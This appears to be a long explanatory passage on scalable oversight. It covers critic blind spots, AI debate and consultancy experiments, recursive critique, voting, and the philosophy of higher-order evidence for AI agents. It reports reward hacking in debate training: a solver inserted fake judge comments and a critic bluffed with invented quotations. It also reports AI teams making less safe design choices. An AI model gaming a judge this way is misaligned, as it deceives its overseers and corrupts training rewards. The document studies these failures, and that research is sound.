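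Suppose a report contains 20 errors, and a critic normally catches 60% of errors. If the critic's weaknesses are unrelated to those of the model that wrote the report, it should find about 12. But if it misses half of the errors because it shares the misconceptions behind them, it can find only 60% of the other ten, which is six. A weaker critic that catches 40% of errors but shares none of the misconceptions would find eight.

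The gap widens with more critics. A second independent critic should catch 60% of the eight errors that the first one missed, for a total of about 17. A second critic with the same blind spots as the answering model would bring the total from six to about eight. Critics with those blind spots will never find more than ten of the errors, however many of them read the report, and their agreement that the rest is fine will look like evidence that it is.

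Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model is worse at judging errors it fails to fix on its own. They showed Gemini 3 Flash pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one had fixed the flaw. Gemini chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix that flaw itself without feedback, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback. This doesn't prove that Gemini has blind spots of its own, because some flaws may be harder for every model to see.

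A more capable judge from the same company had similar trouble. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared revisions that Gemini 3 Flash wrote with and without feedback, where only the version written with feedback had fixed the flaw. It chose that version 54.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% for revisions by the much weaker Qwen3-8B. A critic's success with a weak model's errors may therefore be poor evidence of how well it will do with a strong model's.

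GitHub's Rubber Duck pairs a Claude model with a critic from OpenAI, which should reduce the number of shared blind spots. Using models from different companies may help less than expected, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. To find out, developers would have to measure how many of the answering model's actual errors the critic catches, since a critic could catch planted errors and still miss the errors that the answering model also misses.

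## Do debate and recursive critique help in practice?

Debate and recursive critique are meant for questions that a judge can't check directly, but researchers mostly test them on questions with known answers so that they can tell whether the judge was right. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

### What a weaker judge gains from a critic

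In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a passage that the judge could not read. Debate helped weaker judges more than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. The debaters could quote the passage, so the judges got facts from them as well as arguments. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and image questions. When the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

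*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested five pairs of models on problems where the judge could see everything. The stronger model in each pair wrote an answer and argued for it. Another copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether the answer was right and explained why. The weaker model then judged the answer. Three pairs worked on 976 competition programming problems and two on 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Unlike in some earlier experiments, no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, a requirement that can make consultancy look worse than it is.

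Accuracy would have been a misleading score, because a judge that approves everything does well whenever most answers are right. The researchers used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. For each kind of answer,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and recall is the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 82% for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

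| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked, consultancy | The same, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
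| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The first pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0 when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that gained, judges approved wrong answers 7–10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Fewer mistaken approvals would be especially useful if developers used the verdicts as training rewards, since rewarding wrong answers teaches a model to produce more of them.

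The researchers conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic writes. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Saunders and colleagues expected critics to be better at judging answers than at producing them. Every debater was, but the size of that advantage didn't predict whether debate would help.

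Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. It also included only five pairs, and the ones that gained were the most capable.

In those three pairs, judges that saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so developers could have got verdicts about as good by using the critic's opinion directly. A weaker judge is useful if developers trust it more than the critic, but these critics had no particular incentive to lie.

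Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairs that gained from debate, judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether they read the whole debate or only the opening statements. For the largest Qwen pair, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate, so the benefit seems to have come from the criticism rather than the extra text.

### People as judges

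*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people, run in five versions. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main version, participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

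In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 of 92 people. In the consultancy group it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This comparison favours debate in two ways. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The consultants also had to defend whichever statement the researchers assigned them, including false ones. The two groups' final scores were about nine points apart, which could easily be chance with so few people.

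The researchers also tested whether a debate would correct people's beliefs about related questions. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy on the related questions rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the later figure was not reliably better than guessing. Because people did about as well on the related questions as on the debated ones, the researchers suggest that the benefit carried over. This is weak evidence, since the margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse on the related questions to 15 points better.

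Combining people's judgements helped more. The accuracy of majority votes in small groups rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Confident people were also right more often. Among everyone who had read a debate, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that might be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions, so they had less to gain than the human judges, and every debate gave them a capable argument for a false statement. When the researchers told models to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief about each subject, debate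 helped some of them more, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%.

### Training models through debate

None of the models in these experiments learned from their debates, although Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in August 2026, tested debate as a training method. Reward hacking means getting high rewards without doing the task well. It is common when an AI judge gives the rewards, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

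The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite acted as judge and stayed fixed during training. It judged each solution and its critique eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither reward depended on the answer key. The researchers used the key only to measure accuracy and to train another version of the solver directly for comparison.

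Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell after an early peak. It learned to declare problems flawed and to add fake judge comments to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was also a little higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic, though training with the answer key reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

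The critic did not become especially honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in solutions but also quibbled about the wording of problems. It won almost every debate with long critiques, which tended to convince the judge, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. That limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

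A rebuttal did help when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic often bluffed this judge, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. When the solver could reply, its accuracy came close to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals added nothing with the normal judge, which matches the results for the five pairs of models. But some judges in those pairs rarely checked the critic, and rebuttals didn't help them either, so a weak judge doesn't always benefit from a longer debate.

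All of the training used mathematics problems with definite answers. On subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely plausible. The critic also has to learn alongside the solver. In early trials, debates with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training without a critic.

### Letting the debaters agree

Debaters who can't change sides have to keep defending an answer even if the other side convinces them that it is wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried letting them change their answers. Two models that disagree about a question look for the *crux*, the premise or step that divides them. Each then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's, and explains why. They continue until they agree or have had five turns, and then a weaker model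 reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The test used 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
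| Collaboration | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 points on average, though most of that gap came from one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. Debate also did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments. But always taking the better model's answer would have beaten all of these methods on average, if developers knew which model was better.

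The judges contributed little to the success of collaboration. The two models agreed at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both models settled on the wrong answer, the judge almost never objected. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions honestly, so the method offers little protection against a model trying to mislead. The stronger judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, did about 3 points better with debate, perhaps because they could get useful information from the disagreement.

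### Discussion among equals

Models can also discuss a question without a judge. In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. No model has an assigned side, and a majority vote usually decides the final answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote, using five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions.

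| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote with no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

These are averages, and discussion did help on some tasks. On common-sense questions, two rounds of discussion raised Qwen's score from 83.0% with a vote alone to 85.7%. On simple arithmetic, however, two rounds lowered the score from 99% to 76%.

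Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If five models each have a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. The advantage is smaller if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Choi and colleagues also proved that discussion need not raise a model's expected accuracy. Their proof treats a model's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose the urn contains six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. The model answers by drawing from the urn, so it has a 60% chance of being right. It then reads five answers from models with the same chance of being right and adds a ball for each answer. On average, three of the new balls are for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer becomes

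(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 60%

which is where it started. In a particular discussion, the five answers might happen to be mostly right or mostly wrong, and the belief would move accordingly, but these movements cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*. The result requires that the answers a model reads be right as often, on average, as its own. A model that reads answers from better-informed peers can expect to improve.

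The proof also assumes that every answer adds one ball, whatever argument comes with it, so it describes models that can't tell good reasons from bad ones. If a sound argument added two balls and an unsound one added none, discussion would tend to move the group towards the truth. In the experiment, the small models' average individual accuracy hardly changed from round to round, much as the theory predicts.

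Choi and colleagues tested the effect of a bias towards the truth by using the answer key to stop models from abandoning right answers. Qwen's score after five rounds rose to 82.9%. In a version without the answer key, they had models adopt the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. This improved on ordinary discussion, but the average score was still slightly below that of a vote with no discussion.

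Groups can also talk their members out of correct views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. Outnumbered copies that began with a correct belief gave it up 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered copies that began with a mistaken belief adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But when panels had seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among people, discussion after a debate made almost no difference.

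Members of a team may review one another's work competently and still miss a problem with the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the models had to choose between safety and cost. A team of one manager and eight programmers usually chose less safely than a single copy of the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single copy's program did.

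Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's part. They tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and reviews by the manager. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap, on this task or on a second one about recommending news articles. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety document at the start.

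On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single models to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the safety gap in a statistical analysis, although that doesn't prove they caused it. They explained much less of the gap on the news task. The teams also failed by choosing one goal over another, rather than by giving a wrong answer. Still, their failure shows how a reviewer can be right to approve one part of a program while the whole program does harm.

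### Critiques of critiques

Wen and colleagues first tested recursive critique on people. They gave 32 university graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 for each of five tests. Some participants answered a question directly, some answered after critiquing other people's answers, and some after critiquing other people's critiques. On the mathematics test, accuracy was 66.29% for direct answers, 82.50% for critiques and 90.62% for critiques of critiques.

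Each critique of critiques requires two answers and two critiques first, so the whole process takes about as much work as writing five answers. Wen and colleagues therefore compared critiques of critiques with majority votes that took the same total effort.

| Test | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.29% | 82.50% | 90.62% | 81.81% | 86.61% |
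| Chinese reading | 71.56% | 78.65% | 84.38% | 79.69% | 84.38% |
| Civil service exam | 69.69% | 84.38% | 85.94% | 83.59% | 84.90% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.00% | 75.00% | 79.69% | 78.12% | 77.08% |
| English reading | 49.11% | 58.13% | 60.94% | 55.80% | 60.78% |

On the mathematics test, a critique of critiques scored 24 points higher than a single answer, but 9 points higher than a vote among answers and 4 points higher than a vote among critiques. On the other tests, it beat a vote among critiques by less than 3 points or not at all. One question is worth about 1.6 points, so differences this small could be chance. Most of the improvement over a single answer seems to come from having several people work on the question.

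Participants did more than count the earlier opinions, though. A vote pooling the two answers and two critiques they had read would have scored 81.25% on the mathematics test, about 9 points less than they did. They may have been assessing the critiques or solving the problems afresh. They spent about 15 minutes on each mathematics question at every level, but in Chinese reading the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for a direct answer to 10.3 for a critique of critiques.

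Recursive critique also helped people judge a model on questions that were hard for them, but it added little to what they gained from reading the model's answers. On a set of difficult mathematics questions, people scored 43.75% on their own, while Qwen2.5-72B's first answers scored 63.28%. People who read its answers scored 68.75%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70.31%.

Models did much worse when they carried out the whole process themselves. Across most of the models and tasks Wen and colleagues tested, critiques at every level struggled to beat the first answers. An analysis of Qwen2.5-14B suggests why. When both answers it read were right, its critique gave the right answer 98.4% of the time, but when both were wrong, it did so only 1.1% of the time. When only one was right, it chose correctly 55.5% of the time, little better than chance. It mostly accepted whatever the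 two answers agreed on. Critiques of critiques followed the same pattern.

Training can make models better at this. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, from November 2025, trained its verifier to give each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and at first rewarded it only for matching the scores of human experts. A verifier could then earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. To prevent this, the developers had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The verifier's reward became

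reward = format × (1 − |its score − expert's score|) × quality of the analysis

where the format term is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and the meta-verifier rates the quality from 0 to 1. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a step. A verifier that gives it 0.5 but complains about a different, perfectly sound step would have earned 1 under the old system. It earns nothing under the new one if the meta-verifier notices that the complaint is false.

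The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the meta-verifier both gave the rewards and measured the improvement, some of the rise might reflect what it tends to score highly rather than better analyses.

The developers also used critiques of critiques to label new proofs for training. The verifier analysed each proof several times. Whenever it reported a problem, the developers ran several further checks and used a vote among the results to decide whether the problem was real. If the checks upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received full marks. The developers set aside unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed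 well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

The second level of checking can reject a false report of a problem, but it applies only when an analysis reports one. The system relies on repeating the analysis to catch flaws that a single analysis misses, so if every attempt misses the same flaw, it labels the proof correct.

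## When a reliable critic objects, should the conclusion give way?

A critic can object to an answer without pointing to any mistake in it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), the philosopher Eno Agolli imagines an AI agent that studies a software library and correctly concludes that attackers could use one of its functions to run forbidden commands. An evaluator with an excellent record then reviews the investigation. It finds no specific error but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The warning is wrong in this case, but the agent cannot know that.

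The library's source code is *first-order evidence* because it bears directly on whether attackers can exploit the function. The warning is *higher-order evidence* because it bears on whether the agent's reasoning was sound, and only indirectly on the function. A critique that points out a bug in a particular loop gives first-order evidence about the program. A verdict of "wrong" with no explanation, from a critic with a good record, is mostly higher-order evidence.

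### How evidence about reasoning differs from other evidence

*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) gives the example of a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. The resident becomes less confident in the diagnosis, even though his lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness.

In another of Christensen's examples, a volunteer solves a logic puzzle. Told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, the volunteer concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that they put a drug in the volunteer's coffee that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. This volunteer is immune and reasoned flawlessly, but Christensen thinks they should still become much less confident in their answer. A friend who solved the same puzzle without drinking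 the coffee has no reason to become less confident, even if the friend knows about the drug.

Most evidence doesn't depend on who has it. Suppose jurors have seen a video that seems to show a man called Jocko bragging about a murder. If they learn that Jocko has an identical twin, the video becomes weaker evidence for all of them. If one juror learns that someone has given her a drug that distorts her judgement, the video is as strong as before, but she can't trust her own assessment of it. Unlike Burge's juror, who discovers a fault in their own reasons and so knows what to correct, she may have nothing to correct.

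### Three answers to a mistaken warning

Philosophers disagree about what someone should do when a reliable source wrongly doubts their sound reasoning:

- **The belief yields:** They should give up the conclusion, or at least become much less confident in it.
- **The doubt yields:** They should keep the conclusion and reject the doubt about their reasoning.
- **Both may stand:** They can reasonably keep the conclusion while also believing that their reasoning was probably flawed.

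Christensen's 2010 paper defends the first answer. He asks whether the volunteer should bet heavily on the puzzle answer or, if the question were about a dose for a critically ill patient, write the prescription without having anyone check it. The volunteer might argue, "My answer is right, so I must be immune." But people affected by the drug say the same about absurd answers. Christensen concludes that the volunteer must *bracket* the original reasons, which means setting them aside at least in part. He accepts the drawback that the volunteer ends up doubting something that follows from undisputed facts.

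Michael Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that a correctly reasoned conclusion should stand despite the objection. In his example, Greg and Ben are equally good at arithmetic and do the same calculation, but Greg gets it right and Ben gets it wrong. Titelbaum thinks Greg should keep his answer when he learns that Ben disagrees, and should still keep it if a thousand mathematical experts side with Ben.

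Titelbaum's argument starts from the claim that it is irrational to be *epistemically akratic*, which means believing something while also believing that your evidence doesn't justify it. Suppose someone's evidence requires a belief, but they could rationally think the evidence forbids it. They would be akratic if they kept the belief, and they would be ignoring what their evidence requires if they dropped it. Titelbaum concludes that nobody can rationally make this mistake, or any other mistake about what rationality requires. Experts who persuaded Greg that the numbers supported Ben's answer all along would be leading him into such a mistake.

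Titelbaum admits that it feels preposterous for Greg to hold out against a thousand experts. He also considers how Greg could know that he was the one who got it right, and replies that the rule covers only people who reasoned correctly and isn't meant to help them find out whether they did. This gives developers little help, though it may be a fair account of rationality, because a model that has made Ben's mistake will apply the rule in favour of its own answer. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) argues against Titelbaum's thesis, starting from the natural thought that a rational belief about any subject can be mistaken.

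Maria Lasonen-Aarnio defends the third answer. In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, she describes Lobelia, who is in a hut in the Pyrenees and uses the evidence in a real criminal case to work out that Penelope is guilty. A friend who specialises in expedition medicine tells Lobelia that she has hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. The friend is mistaken. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Lobelia can still know that Penelope did it, since the evidence about the crime hasn't changed. In *Higher‐Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014), she argues that correct rules can conflict in cases like this, so that a person ought both to believe something and to suspend judgement about it.

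Sophie Horowitz objects that allowing both attitudes would permit an absurd kind of reasoning that philosophers call *bootstrapping*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot who repeatedly learns that she might have hypoxia. She could keep all of her conclusions, count each one as a success, and infer from this record that she was never impaired.

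Christensen no longer thinks akrasia is always irrational. In *Disagreement, Drugs, etc.* (2016), he found that the most promising way of taking higher-order evidence into account makes akrasia more common than people suppose. In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), he argued that it is sometimes rational. *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (2021) concludes that the case for principles forbidding akrasia is surprisingly weak.

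### The best argument for deferring

Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Lobelia can keep her knowledge but still criticises her for ignoring the doctor, because people can't ignore only the mistaken warnings. She compares this to climbers checking their knots every time. Checking only the bad knots would be more efficient, but a climber who could pick those out would already have noticed the mistake. Lobelia likewise can't tell whether her reasoning is fine or only seems fine, so the same stubbornness would lead her to keep mistaken conclusions on other days.

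Suppose 90% of warnings like the doctor's are right. Someone who always ignores them will keep many false beliefs and a few true ones. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief is worse than a true belief is good, so suspending judgement is the better habit whenever at least half of the beliefs kept would be false. If Lobelia learned only that her chance of developing hypoxia had been 10%, keeping her belief might be the better habit. The argument therefore supports deferring to critics who are usually right, but not to every critic.

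This argument avoids much of the dispute about rationality, because deferring can be the best policy even if Lobelia's belief is perfectly justified. It also applies to an AI agent that receives a warning from an outside evaluator and can't tell when the evaluator is wrong. But deferring only removes a conclusion and doesn't supply a correct one, so it can prevent errors without raising the repair rate.

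### An agent that can sometimes tell

Agolli replies that some AI agents might be able to do what Lobelia can't. His example involves an outside evaluator and two processes inside the agent. One process determines whether the agent keeps a conclusion, and the other, its *self-assessment*, judges whether the conclusion is justified. In the software case, the agent accepts the evaluator's warning in its self-assessment but keeps its conclusion anyway, so it is akratic.

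Developers could prevent this with a *veto*, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects. Agolli argues that a veto can make an agent worse if the process that keeps conclusions has better information than the self-assessment. That process might use an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound, while the self-assessment has no access to the signal and no record of how well the signal works. A language model might be sensitive to a mistake but unable to take it into account when judging its own reasoning, although we tend to assume that people who can do the first can also do the second.

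Agolli illustrates this with 1,000 conclusions that the evaluator has warned about. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 conclusions are *ill-founded* (they came from defective reasoning) and 100 are *well-founded*. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns a point, keeping an ill-founded one loses a point, and giving up a conclusion scores zero. The signal is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones.

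| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to every warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore every warning | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

The agent should defer to the evaluator when it lacks the signal, as Lasonen-Aarnio's argument suggests. With the signal, the agent does better by keeping 140 of the conclusions, because the evaluator is right about only 45 of them (32%), compared with 90% of all the conclusions it warns about. The evaluator's overall record is therefore a poor guide to cases where the agent has a strong signal.

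The result depends on the scoring and on a very good signal. When only one warned conclusion in ten is well-founded, the signal has to be more than nine times as common among well-founded conclusions as among ill-founded ones. Agolli's is 19 times as common. If the agent lost two points for each ill-founded conclusion it kept, the policy would score only +5. If it lost three, the policy would score −40 and the agent should defer.

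### A self-assessment that is right 920 times

The self-assessment in this example also has some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed step. It approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise. Agolli divides the 1,000 cases like this:

| Signal | Self-assessment | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
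| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right 920 times out of 1,000: it approves 40 well-founded conclusions and rejects 880 ill-founded ones. Even so, giving it a veto would lower the score from 50 to 37. A veto makes a difference only when the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. In the 101 cases where this happens, the veto would remove 57 well-founded conclusions and 44 ill-founded ones.

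Most of the self-assessment's success comes from the 836 ill-founded conclusions that the agent would have dropped anyway. A separate critic's success could also come mostly from conclusions the model would have dropped without it. Developers who want to let a critic overrule a model need to know how often the critic is right when the two disagree, which can be very different from how often it is right overall.

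Agolli also gives an example in which an agent should give way to its self-assessment, although the conflict looks just like the one in the software case. An auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that someone paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The self-assessment correctly rejects it, but the agent keeps it anyway.

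He also compares two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions. In each group, 100 conclusions are well-founded, and the agent keeps 140 conclusions, but the self-assessment rejects all 140. In one group, 95 of the 140 are well-founded, so a veto lowers the score from 50 to 0. In the other, only 45 are, so a veto raises the score from −50 to 0. A rule based only on the warnings and the disagreements can't distinguish the two groups.

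Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree has the same weakness. The agent might learn to drop bad conclusions, but it might also learn to drop good ones, or to approve whatever it has already concluded. Agreement would rise in each case, so developers would need an independent measure of whether the agent was reasoning better.

### Checking instead of withdrawing

An objection can justify checking a conclusion even when it doesn't justify dropping it. In Agolli's example, about 97% of the kept conclusions that pass the self-assessment are well-founded, compared with 56% of those that fail it. Suppose the agent now reports its conclusions to others, gaining a point for each well-founded one and losing a point for each ill-founded one. Each check deducts 0.2 points and always shows whether the reasoning was sound, so the agent can withhold the ill-founded conclusions.

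Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions without checking them would score 57 − 44 = 13. Checking them first would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would lower the score, because only one is ill-founded. The best policy is to check only the disputed conclusions, which brings the total for reporting to 73.8, compared with 50 if the agent reports everything unchecked. The self-assessment is therefore useful for choosing which conclusions to check, even though rejecting every conclusion it disputes would do harm.

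Under Agolli's proposal, *Comparative Authority*, an objection from the self-assessment gives the agent a reason to look again. The agent should have to withdraw its conclusion only if there is evidence that withdrawing after such objections improves its choices about what to keep. In the meantime, it might mark a finding as disputed or postpone an action that it couldn't undo.

He would also like developers to give the self-assessment access to the signal, or to evidence of how often the agent is right when it keeps a conclusion. The self-assessment in the example could then use the fact that 57 of the 101 disputed conclusions are well-founded, and it would no longer reject them. But it should keep its own checks, because a self-assessment that only repeated the agent's decisions would add no information.

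Agolli's proposal differs from the pilot's bootstrapping because the pilot counts her own disputed conclusions as successes, whereas Agolli's agent would need a record that someone had established by comparing its conclusions with the facts. A philosopher who agrees with Christensen's 2010 paper could accept the proposal in some cases. If the signal counts as evidence for the agent, it may outweigh the warning, and the mistake would be in the self-assessment that overlooked the signal.

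Some readers may doubt that an AI agent has beliefs, in which case it can't be akratic in the strict sense. Agolli replies that his advice to developers doesn't depend on whether the agent has beliefs. Even if the conclusion and the self-assessment are only outputs of two processes, someone still has to decide which output should prevail.

### What researchers have measured

Agolli invented the numbers in his example to show what is possible. The closest measurements are in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, for which Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The probes worked best when they used the activity at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

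Orgad and colleagues measured how often each method would rank a random right answer above a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions, a probe of a small Mistral model scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74 at best. On mathematics questions, the probe scored 0.92 and the model's own assessment scored 0.60. So the model's internal activity contained information about its errors that its self-assessments did not reflect.

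That isn't enough to show that any model resembles Agolli's agent. The probes detected correct answers, not sound reasoning, and a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning or a wrong one by reasoning well from misleading information. No study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning. Researchers also apply probes from outside the model, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. Orgad and colleagues found that some models repeatedly gave wrong answers even though probes could identify the right one from the models' internal activity. Their probes also worked poorly on tasks that required different skills from the training tasks.

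Other parts of Agolli's argument have some support. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence strongly affected whether it kept an answer after contrary advice, so a model can use an internal signal to decide what to keep. Agolli also cites experiments by Jack Lindsey, who inserted known concepts into models' internal activity and asked the models about their own states. Even under the best conditions, the most capable models succeeded only about 20% of the time, which suggests that self-assessments have limited access to what happens inside a model. But nobody has shown that a model given a credible warning is guided by a signal of sound reasoning that its self-assessment misses.

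A score of 0.85 might not be good enough anyway. A yes-or-no signal with that score could be present in 85% of well-founded cases and 15% of ill-founded ones. In Agolli's example, an agent that relied on it would keep 85 well-founded conclusions and 135 ill-founded ones, for a total of −50. It would do better to defer. Probes give graded scores, so developers could set a stricter cut-off, but the agent would then keep fewer of its well-founded conclusions.

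The closest behavioural evidence is how Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to challenges on the counter problems. It kept about 94% of its correct derivations and, at best, about 43% of its faulty ones. At those rates, an agent in Agolli's example would keep 94 well-founded conclusions and 387 ill-founded ones, which is far worse than deferring. The comparison is rough because the challenges came from a user with no record of being right, and Sonnet might have given way more often to a reliable critic.

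### How to test the argument

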